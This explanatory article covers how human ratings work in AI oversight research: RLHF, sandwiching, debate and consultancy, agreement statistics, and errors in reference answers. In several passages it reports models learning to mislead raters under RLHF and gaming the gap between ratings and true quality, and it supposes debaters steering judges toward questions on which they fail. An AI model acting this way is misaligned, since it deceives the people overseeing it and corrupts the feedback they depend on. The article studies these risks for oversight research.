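# Human ratings of AI outputs in oversight research: how expertise, practice, time limits and instructions change the results

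## How oversight research uses human judgements

Developers of AI language models rely on people to judge the models' output. A person reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and records whether it is correct, safe or good. Researchers call that person a rater, or a judge when AI systems argue in front of them. Oversight researchers study how people can check and correct AI systems, and much of their evidence consists of these ratings. The ratings depend on who gives them and under what conditions.

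Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long text correctly. Raters saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They marked their level of confidence in one answer or the other, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. One question asks what the author sees as a drawback of emotion's current role in politics. The model chooses the answer that emotion lets people, especially men, avoid confronting their anxieties, and cites a party leader who wept during a conference speech. The passage does mention her weeping, a few lines in, but it is harder to establish whether the author draws that conclusion from it. Three minutes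 is too short to read the whole passage. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) puts the normal reading time for stories from the same collection at 15 to 30 minutes.

All of these choices (the rater, the material on the screen, the time, the question, the pay) make up the study's protocol.

### Three uses of a rating

A developer can train a model on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects many ratings, trains a second model to predict them, and then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is mainly about this use of ratings as a training signal.

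An experimenter can also treat human verdicts as the result. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers, so the three-minute verdicts were their data. Verdicts can also be the standard for scoring other verdicts. In the same study, the reference answer, or gold label, was the collective choice of three to five earlier readers who had no time limit. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used human ratings in both ways. They asked people recruited online to check facts in AI-written sentences, then scored those people against labels from other, more reliable raters.

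The effect of a rater's mistake depends on what the ratings are used for. For example, raters may tend to accept any answer that comes with a quotation, whether or not the quotation supports it. In an experiment on raters, this habit is a finding, which the researcher measures by comparing the verdicts with the reference answers and counting the wrong acceptances. But if the researcher uses the same ratings to measure a model, a model that has only started to quote more will wrongly appear to have improved.

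Training a model on these ratings rewards it for quoting, so it quotes more. Raters then judge a larger share of its output carelessly. Wen and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it.

If careless raters habitually accept badly supported answers, gold labels built from their ratings will mark those answers as correct without showing the habit behind them. The study then scores a careful rater who rejects such an answer as wrong and the careless raters as right. Collecting more ratings will not reveal the problem, because the error is in the gold labels.

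### Scalable oversight and the sandwich design

Researchers use readers with little time to simulate a harder case, in which even an expert with plenty of time could not tell whether the model was right. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed methods for supervising such systems. UK AISI gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run, and describes the general idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Some authors use "scalable oversight" to mean overseeing a very large number of outputs, which is why Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight".

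AI companies routinely use RLHF but, as far as outsiders can tell, not the newer methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory running a scalable oversight protocol in production. The experiments therefore mostly test proposed methods.

If a model outperforms every human, nobody can tell whether raters judged it correctly. To get around this, Bowman and colleagues adopted an approach that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice,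 without consulting clinicians or medical literature. They keep trying until they are convinced they have succeeded. Clinicians then check whether they have, and the researchers revise the method and start again. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, for situations where no expert can catch the failures.

Many studies simplify this by replacing the experts with an existing answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did in their own question-answering experiment. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the experts. The less able party is a user without the software expertise to verify what the model builds, and an expert who took no part in the work scores how close the result comes to what the user wanted.

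A sandwiching experiment needs raters who know less than the model, and a reference answer that somebody can vouch for. In 2022 such raters were hard to find, because no system broadly exceeded human ability. They are easier to find now. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built matched the reference answer on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for their human raters, who had not been handicapped. Researchers still need a trustworthy answer, so they tend to choose questions that some people can answer well. They then have to choose raters who can't already answer those questions, or prevent the raters from working out the answers as those people did.

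One way is to choose lay raters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave them questions that they expected to be hard without specialised knowledge, on which the model scored 75%. Another is to limit time, as in the three-minute task. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for a story, and also left out of their results the one participant on each task who did better alone than the model. Researchers can also withhold the source text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let the AI systems that argued a case read an article and kept it from the judge, who saw only the passages they chose to quote. (The judges in that study were weaker language models standing in for people.)

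These handicaps differ in how easily they can be overcome. A good quotation may be all that a rater needs when the article is hidden, since they could understand the article if they saw it, but it helps much less when the rater can't follow the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues criticise earlier debate experiments for relying mostly on hidden text, and argue that the gap between people and far more capable systems will extend to reasoning and other skills. Their results partly support this concern. Debate generally helped judges when an article was hidden, but helped little or not at all on text questions with nothing hidden. Success in experiments that hide the text is therefore rather weak evidence about raters who lack the skill.

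### What the rater gets to see

Most oversight experiments give the rater some help from an AI system, and a handful of arrangements recur.

In consultancy, a single AI argues to the judge for an answer the researchers have assigned to it, which is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and advised their judges to press for plenty of evidence because nobody would present any for the other side.

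In open consultancy, the AI instead argues for the answer it would itself give. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, who also wanted to train the AI to be as convincing as possible. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues include that training, so their versions are probably easier for the judge than the one Roger proposed.

A judge who agrees with everything scores 50% in consultancy, where researchers assign the answers, but 75% in open consultancy with a model that is right three times in four. Assigning the answers has the advantage of giving researchers as many wrong cases to study as right ones, but it makes deference look much worse than it would with a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues chose open consultancy because they wanted raters to know that the model was correct most of the time, as a real overseer probably would.

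In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend against an opponent with an incentive to expose it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy, using human judges who already hold beliefs about the COVID-19 claims they assess.

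In AI-written critique, a model writes comments on the flaws in an output, and the rater reads them before giving a verdict. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that such comments helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws the summaries' writers had planted to mislead.

### Accuracy and the false positive rate

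Researchers compare arrangements like these by scoring the verdicts against the reference answers. In an invented example, a rater judges 100 outputs, 60 of which are correct.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference answer, here 54 plus 24 out of 100, or 78%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 16 out of 70, or 23%. The rater approves 70 outputs although only 60 are correct, so the approval rate alone would overstate how often the model is correct.

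Accuracy can rise even if the rater learns nothing. Suppose the model improves until 90 of its 100 outputs are correct, and the rater still accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 87%, but a rater who accepted everything unread would score 90%, with a false positive rate of 100%. Since the point of oversight is to catch wrong outputs, the false positive rate is often more informative than accuracy. It is not sufficient on its own, because a useless rater who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

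A false positive can also occur either because the check is too weak to expose the error or because the person carries out a good check badly. An experiment that reports only verdicts does not distinguish between these causes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets separate mathematical bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human executes the check incorrectly.

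### Random error and shared error

Researchers can compensate for unreliable raters by asking several and taking the majority judgement. This works less well when the raters make the same mistakes.

Random errors fall on different outputs for different raters, such as when one person misreads a date and another loses concentration. A majority vote removes most of these errors, but it doesn't remove shared errors, which nearly all raters make on the same outputs. If each rater has only a 40% chance of judging a particular output correctly, a majority of five independent raters will be right about 32% of the time, and a majority of a hundred will almost certainly be wrong.

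In a study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority voting, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised that to 80.6%. If five such raters had made errors independently, and every sentence had been equally hard, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the real votes had more than two options and the reference answers may contain mistakes. Still, the shortfall is large, and the most likely explanation is that many raters got the same sentences wrong.

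Recchia and colleagues single out two well-known causes of shared error: automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Hiring more people with the same bias does not reduce it.

Errors that people share are especially troublesome when an AI system can influence which questions reach the human. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers people who are wrong on only a small fraction of questions, with nobody knowing which ones. A protocol can manage random noise by asking repeatedly, but it has to find different questions to ask when the error is shared. A low error rate on the questions people normally meet offers little protection, because trained debaters might steer towards the strange questions on which people fail. A commenter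 asked how anyone could measure the error rate without reference answers. One reply was to spend far more effort on some of the questions, with larger and more expert teams and more time. This can help, but only where more effort produces better answers.

The same arithmetic applies when a safety assessment combines several research results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the assessment will be overconfident if it treats the results as independent when their uncertainties are correlated.

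### True quality, human rating, learned predictor

RLHF adds one more step between a rater's mistake and its consequences, so Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a program that works. The human rating is a person's judgement of the output, typically made under a time limit. The learned predictor automatically stands in for that person during training, because asking a human about every output would cost too much.

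The distance between what training rewards and what the developer wants therefore has two parts:

learned predictor − true quality = (learned predictor − human rating) + (human rating − true quality)

Fitting the predictor to thousands of ratings averages out much of the raters' random error, but any habit they share remains, because the predictor learns consistent patterns in the ratings.

A model can raise its score by exploiting the difference between the predictor and the human rating, or the difference between the human rating and true quality. When it exploits only the first difference, people can usually see that something has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation system that learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure, by writing barely readable summaries. A developer who looked at a few would have rejected them. When the model exploits the second difference,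 looking at a few examples may not help, because the developer can make the same mistakes as the raters.

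## Agreement between raters, and why it is not accuracy

Researchers usually check ratings by having two or more people judge some of the same outputs and reporting how often they agree. This check is easy to run because it needs no reference answer. Without one, however, it cannot show that any rater is right, since raters who share a bad habit will also give matching verdicts.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

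Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. With more than two raters, researchers can average this share over all pairs. They can also count only the outputs on which everyone agrees, which usually gives a lower figure.

Some matches are luck. Two people who toss a coin for every output will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

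Here pₒ is the raw agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the two raters would match if each kept their own overall rate of accepting outputs but gave the verdicts without looking. If one rater accepts a share *a* of the outputs and the other accepts a share *b*, then

pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. If both raters accept every output, the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

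Cohen's version needs two raters who have both judged every output. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters, provided each output gets the same number of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with gaps, which is useful when hundreds of people each judge a small part of a dataset. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between two verdicts on the same output, and Dₑ is the average difference between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole study. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the difference is either 0 or 1. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers can square the difference, so that a 4 and a 5 count as 1 apart and a 1 and a 5 count as 16 apart. Weighted kappa, which compares two raters, also weights disagreements by their size.

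Researchers often attach words to these numbers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the customary bands, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". It also cites 0.67 as a common minimum for drawing research conclusions. The bands stay the same whatever mix of outputs is rated, even though the mix can change the numbers enormously.

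### When nearly every output gets the same verdict

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways in which that could happen.

| | Nearly all accepted | Evenly mixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both accept | 90 | 45 |
| Both reject | 0 | 45 |
| Only rater A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
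| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs and disagree on ten. If each rater accepts 95 outputs, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each accepts 50, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. Kappa is lower for the same rate of agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other, which statisticians call the prevalence problem.

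In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted the items of a translated benchmark into two categories. In one set of labels, all three agreed on 84% of the items and pairs agreed on 89% on average, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures imply that about 92% of the labels fell into one category.

The same study also reports a value of 0.88 for Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of verdicts in one of them, so it shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided. For the invented raters who accept nearly everything, estimated chance agreement is 9.5% instead of 90.5%, and AC1 is 0.89.

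In oversight research, it would often be a mistake to treat the low kappa as a glitch and report AC1 instead. Those two raters rejected five outputs each and did not have a single rejection in common. If the purpose is to catch bad outputs, they have given no sign that they can do it consistently, and the low kappa correctly reflects this. A simple remedy is to report how often the second rater also rejects an output that the first rejected. That figure is 0% for the raters who accept nearly everything and 90% for the raters with the even mix.

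The prevalence problem also complicates the claim that raters agree less about the outputs of stronger models. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) asked six language models for Persian idioms and proverbs. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, as a real expression with the wrong meaning, or as an invention. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the raters agreed more on weak models, whose inventions were obvious, than on stronger ones such as GPT-4.1, whose errors were subtler. If so, human checking would become less dependable as models improved.

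Their figures only partly support the claim. When the models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning, the two speakers agreed on 94.0% of the outputs from Qwen3-235B, the weakest model, and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1. But agreement was lowest, at 83.5%, on DeepSeek-V3, which was right less than a fifth of the time. Measured by kappa, agreement was instead lower for Qwen (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.84).

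The label counts from a second task, translating English idioms, show why kappa reverses the order. About 94% of Qwen's translations were invented, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree 89% of the time. GPT-4.1's translations were more varied (65% correct, 10% wrong in meaning and 25% invented), which puts chance agreement near 50%. The speakers agreed on 95.9% of Qwen's translations (kappa 0.58) and 90.2% of GPT-4.1's (kappa 0.80). Neither raw agreement nor kappa isolates subtle errors. A better test would take only the wrong outputs and compare how often the speakers disagreed about each model's.

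### Complete agreement with 40% accuracy

Correcting for chance removes coincidences. It does nothing about two people who make the same mistake for the same reason.

Two hypothetical raters who know no physics judge 100 answers to physics questions. Both accept every answer that shows its working and reject every answer that doesn't. Seventy answers show working, and 25 of those are correct. Of the other 30, 15 are correct. The raters agree on all 100 answers, so raw agreement is 100% and kappa and alpha are both 1. But they correctly accept only 25 answers and correctly reject only 15, an accuracy of 40%. They also accept 45 of the 60 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 75%.

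Something similar may have happened with the AI judges in Mao's *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). Two models agreed with a kappa of 0.71 but almost never used one of the four labels. Mao suspects that the two models share a cautious default.

Low agreement between two raters can show that their verdicts contain many errors, but high agreement can't show that errors are rare. When the raters give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on a share A of the outputs, their average accuracy must therefore be between (1 − A) / 2 and (1 + A) / 2. With 70% agreement, it could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. With 100% agreement, the range is 0% to 100%, so the agreement rate gives no information about accuracy.

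### What a majority vote recovers

Take five raters who are each right 75% of the time on every output, independently of one another. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10(0.75³)(0.25²) + 5(0.75⁴)(0.25) + 0.75⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.896

That is the source of the 90% that the Google DeepMind fact-checkers missed, with a majority vote that was right 80.6% of the time.

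Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "Inaccurate" and "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that every sentence is equally hard, which is surely false. The next table compares three invented sets of outputs. In each set, a single rater is right 75% of the time, and raters' verdicts on any given output are independent of each other.

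| Outputs | Two raters agree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| All equally hard (75% right on each) | 62.5% | 90% |
| Half obvious (100% right), half pure guesswork (50%) | 75% | 75% |
| Four-fifths easy (90% right), one-fifth misleading (15%) | 80.5% | 80% |

When all outputs are equally hard, the raters agree least and voting helps most, because they make mistakes on different outputs. When every rater gets the obvious outputs right and guesses on the rest, voting doesn't help, because five guesses are no better than one. When some outputs are misleading, voting corrects slips on the easy outputs but confirms the error on the misleading ones. The result happens to be very close to the DeepMind figure.

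Adding more votes would widen the differences in accuracy. The majority vote of 25 raters would be right more than 99% of the time if all the outputs were equally hard. It would stay at 75% if raters had to guess on half of the outputs, and would level off at 80% if a fifth of the outputs were misleading.

So a majority vote that is less accurate than expected does not by itself show that people share a false belief, because they may simply not know the answer. Researchers with reference answers can look at the outputs the majority got wrong. Evenly split votes suggest that people were guessing, while lopsided votes suggest that something misled them. The DeepMind study offers some direct evidence that difficulty was uneven. On the 280 sentences about which its AI fact-checker was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time, which implies about 82% on the rest. That difference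 is too small to explain the whole shortfall, though an AI's confidence is presumably only a rough guide to what people find hard.

### More raters or more questions

Extra votes on the same output can improve that output's label, but a researcher who wants to know how well people do on average may learn more by adding questions instead.

In the confirmation-bias experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave a probability for each answer to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The researchers converted the probability of the correct answer into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions. The standard deviation was 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions.

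Log-odds of 1.2 correspond to a probability of about 77%. Moving one standard deviation down or up among the people changes that to 71% or 82%, while moving one standard deviation among the questions changes it to 59% or 89%. Differences between questions therefore mattered far more than differences between people.

If P people each answer the same I questions, the variance of the overall average is roughly

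σ²(people) / P + σ²(questions) / I + σ²(remainder) / (P × I)

The model included 97 people and 48 questions. It left out nine people who had not described their background. The contribution from people is 0.29² / 97, or about 0.0009. The contribution from questions is 0.85² / 48, or about 0.015, which is about 17 times as large. The remainder covers everything particular to one person on one question. Even if its standard deviation were 2, its contribution would be only 2² / (97 × 48), or about 0.0009.

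Without the remainder, the standard error of the average is 0.126. Doubling the number of people would reduce it only to 0.124, which is hardly worth paying for, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 0.092. The gain from adding questions matters only if the researcher wants to generalise to other questions like these. If the researcher wants only the average on these 48 questions, their difficulty is fixed and adds no uncertainty.

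Recchia and colleagues gave AI-written research guidance to one group but not the other, and both groups answered the same questions. A hard question lowers both averages by about the same amount, so its difficulty cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Differences between people remain, because each person belongs to only one group. With about 48 people in each group, these differences give the comparison a standard error of about 0.06, which recruiting more people would reduce. If each group had answered its own set of 48 questions, chance differences in difficulty between the sets would have raised the standard error to about 0.18.

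The cancellation is incomplete if the guidance helps on some questions and harms on others. A study with 48 questions then has only 48 chances to observe the guidance's effect, however many people answer them. This is easy to overlook because a study with thousands of individual ratings looks large.

### How much raters agree in practice

Early work on human feedback found moderate agreement between raters, who would agree 50% of the time if they chose between two replies at random. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that researchers comparing summaries agreed about 73% of the time. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among the people who supplied the training comparisons and 77% among a separate group. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the company's researchers agreed with its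 crowd workers about 63% of the time.

Using expert raters has not solved the problem. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets, without telling them which came from an AI. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI's reply to a health question met a written criterion. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators judged whether models had refused a request, and whether the reply was harmful or helpful. Mao had two readers decide whether later astronomy papers had answered a research question, partly addressed it, posed it again, or ignored it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang,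 Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people rated the same pairs of AI replies.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which piece of professional work is better (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71% | |
| Whether a reply meets a medical criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas) | about 78% | just under 0.4 |
| Whether a model refused, in English (*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*) | 100% | 1.00 |
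| Whether the reply was harmful (same study) | 95.6% | 0.70 to 0.98, by model |
| Whether the reply was helpful (same study) | 90.4% | 0.64 to 0.98, by model |
| What later papers did with a research question (Mao) | 41–44% | 0.17 |
| Which reply is better, MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | | 0.27, weighted |
| Which reply is better, HelpSteer2 (same study) | | 0.39, weighted |

The chance-corrected figure for the physicians is a rough calculation from two published numbers. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had just two graders, and they passed 77% of replies, which makes chance agreement about 65%. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% from the original HealthBench paper, but those are probably F1 scores, which give the rarer verdict the same weight as the more common one.

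Agreement seems to depend at least as much on the question as on the rater. Across 720 English replies, the two evaluators never differed on whether the model had refused, which is easy to see, but they differed on the helpfulness of 69, which takes more judgment. Mao's two readers used written definitions and worked examples and still agreed on fewer than half the items. Mao attributes this to the categories, which is plausible, although the sample was only 90 items and he was one of the readers. He did not know which system had produced each question.

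Researchers can also raise agreement by changing the procedure. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tried asking people which of two replies was more reasonable. People struggled to choose when both replies made sense, so the researchers settled on asking whether a single reply was reasonable. This is a sensible way to get steadier verdicts, but the answers don't show whether one acceptable reply is better than another.

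Discussion has a similar effect. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified the results of a method for explaining models' mistakes. On an initial set of 21 cases, they agreed 71.4% of the time, with a confidence interval from 50% to 86%. After they discussed their disagreements and aligned their definitions, agreement was 88.2%. The study's main results rest on the labels from after the discussion. Agreement may have risen because the annotators cleared up a misunderstanding or because one deferred to the other, and only an outside check on the labels could show which.

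### Noise or information

All of this assumes that disagreement is a defect. Researchers therefore usually keep the majority verdict and drop the dissent, or discard the outputs on which raters disagree most. HelpSteer2's public release left out such outputs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this discards real information. They looked at pairs of replies where raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. These disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. In other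 pairs, the request was ambiguous. Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Factual errors or garbled output played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

If three people out of five prefer the short reply about necklaces, a majority label records it as better, just as it would if all five did. The two who preferred the long reply made no mistake, and their votes show that users differ. Zhang and colleagues found that predictors trained in the standard way favour one reply about as strongly on pairs where people disagree as on pairs where they agree.

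The percentages are uncertain. The researchers inferred each cause from the replies and did not ask the raters to explain their choices. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. A rater who misses a factual error and picks the longer reply could easily seem to prefer detail. Still, a great many of the apparent differences of taste would have to be errors to overturn the main finding.

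How far this carries over to oversight depends on what the raters are judging. Two raters can reasonably differ about whether a reply is too long, but if they disagree about whether a program deletes the wrong file, one of them is wrong. The medical verdicts fall in between, since a criterion may be a matter of fact or may call for clinical judgement. A separate group of physicians had tagged many of the health questions by the kind of uncertainty involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed about as often where the medical evidence was ambiguous (13.4% of cases) as where there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was badly worded or left out relevant facts about the patient. The researchers could reduce this disagreement by supplying the missing facts.

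The uncertainty tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A few unusual physicians were not the cause either, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variation in the verdicts themselves. Differences in physicians' general leniency made up 2.4% and differences between criteria 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. They interpret this remainder as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. That looks too pessimistic, because their model has no term for the individual case. The remainder must therefore also include real differences between good and bad replies, on which the physicians often agreed.

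The rest could be stable differences of opinion, which physicians would repeat if they graded the same case a month later, or momentary inconsistency, probably from physicians who were unsure. The data cannot separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. The inconsistency could be substantial, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

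## How the reference answer is fixed, and what its errors do

Measuring raters' accuracy requires a reference answer, which usually also comes from people. Like raters, these people can make mistakes because they lose patience or don't know enough. Researchers therefore make sure they have an advantage over the raters, such as more time, more expertise or advance knowledge of where the error is.

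### Ways of making a reference answer

The most direct way to set a reference answer is to ask experts and let them take as long as they need. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of datasets of solutions with marked errors. For one of these datasets, the researchers gave 319 medical exam questions to clinicians, two for each question, and let them search online. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Even so, each of them matched the exam's answer key only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither clinician gave the key's answer. Those questions may have been very hard, the key may have been wrong, or British practice may differ from the American practice the exam assumes. The researchers could not tell which, so they left the 97 questions out of their results.

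When a task demands attention more than training, a vote among careful readers is cheaper. The reference answers for the three-minute reading task came from such a vote. Researchers can also leave close calls unsettled. Recchia and colleagues had two medical reviewers check every sentence of some AI-written arguments about surgery, and called a sentence flawed only if both objected. If only one objected, they labelled the sentence ambiguous, as happened with 479 of the 2,383 sentences. Dropping ambiguous sentences gives cleaner labels but probably an easier test, since raters are likely to struggle with them too.

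In adjudication, experts judge separately and somebody then settles their disagreements, often after a discussion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, has a senior expert settle them. The company rewrites a criterion if experts keep disagreeing about it. Adjudication gives every item a label, but the labels on the hardest items may depend on one person's judgment.

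Researchers can check computer code with automated tests, which give the same result every time but cover only what their author thought to test.

Finally, a researcher can plant an error in a sound output. The researcher then knows what is wrong and where, though somebody still has to check that the error is real. Recchia and colleagues started with 187 questions that had written solutions, mostly in mathematics and science, and asked GPT-4 to corrupt the solutions. They discarded solutions that already contained mistakes, were too brief to verify, or had not been corrupted sensibly, and kept 95. In four of these, the corrupted working still led to the correct answer. Planted errors may also differ from those models make unprompted.

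The need for a reference answer also affects what researchers ask raters to judge. Jain and colleagues had people check single sentences instead of whole replies because reliable labels were easier to collect that way. Raters could call a sentence "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed", but the researchers counted all three as "Inaccurate". A rater who found no source for a claim therefore got the same credit as one who found proof that it was false.

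### Random errors in the reference

Let *a* be a rater's true accuracy and *e* the share of reference answers that are wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, and the rater's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the reference. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers outputs on which the rater and the reference are both right. The second covers outputs on which both are wrong. These count as matches because only one wrong verdict is possible, so both gave the same one.

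If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a rater who is right 90% of the time scores 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, and a rater who is right 80% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. The true difference of 10 points appears as 8. In general, if a fraction e of the reference answers is wrong, a rater with true accuracy a scores e + (1 − 2e)a, so differences between raters are multiplied by 1 − 2e, or 0.8 here. A perfect rater scores 90%, while someone who tosses a coin still scores 50%.

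In addition to the two-point loss, scores near 80% vary more by chance than scores near 90%. Together, these effects mean a researcher would need roughly twice as many ratings to detect the difference between these two raters.

Errors in the reference can distort the false positive rate much more. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct, and a rater accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. If the reference mislabels a tenth of each group, it marks 18 outputs as wrong, and 9 of those are correct. The rater accepts about 8 of these 9 and about 4 of the 9 that really are wrong. The measured false positive rate is about 65%, although the true rate is 40%. This distortion grows as models improve, because errors become rarer and mislabelled correct outputs make up more of the outputs marked wrong.

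A researcher who knows *e*, the error rate of the reference answers, can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting *e* and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. But *e* is rarely known, and the correction fails if the mistakes are not independent.

### Errors that the rater and the reference share

If *c* is the share of outputs on which the rater and the reference are both wrong, then both are right on a share a − e + c, and

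measured accuracy = a − e + 2c

A rater's score is higher than their true accuracy whenever they repeat more than half of the reference's mistakes. If 10% of reference answers are wrong, a rater who is right 80% of the time but repeats every one of those mistakes scores 90%. A more accurate rater, who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the reference's, scores 82%.

The people who set the reference answers are likely to share the raters' errors if they work under the same conditions or see the same AI output. Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026), for instance, let its adjudicator see the AI's comments. The AI's average error on a five-point scale was 0.55 against the adjudicated scores but 0.85 against a consensus of experts who had not seen the AI's comments.

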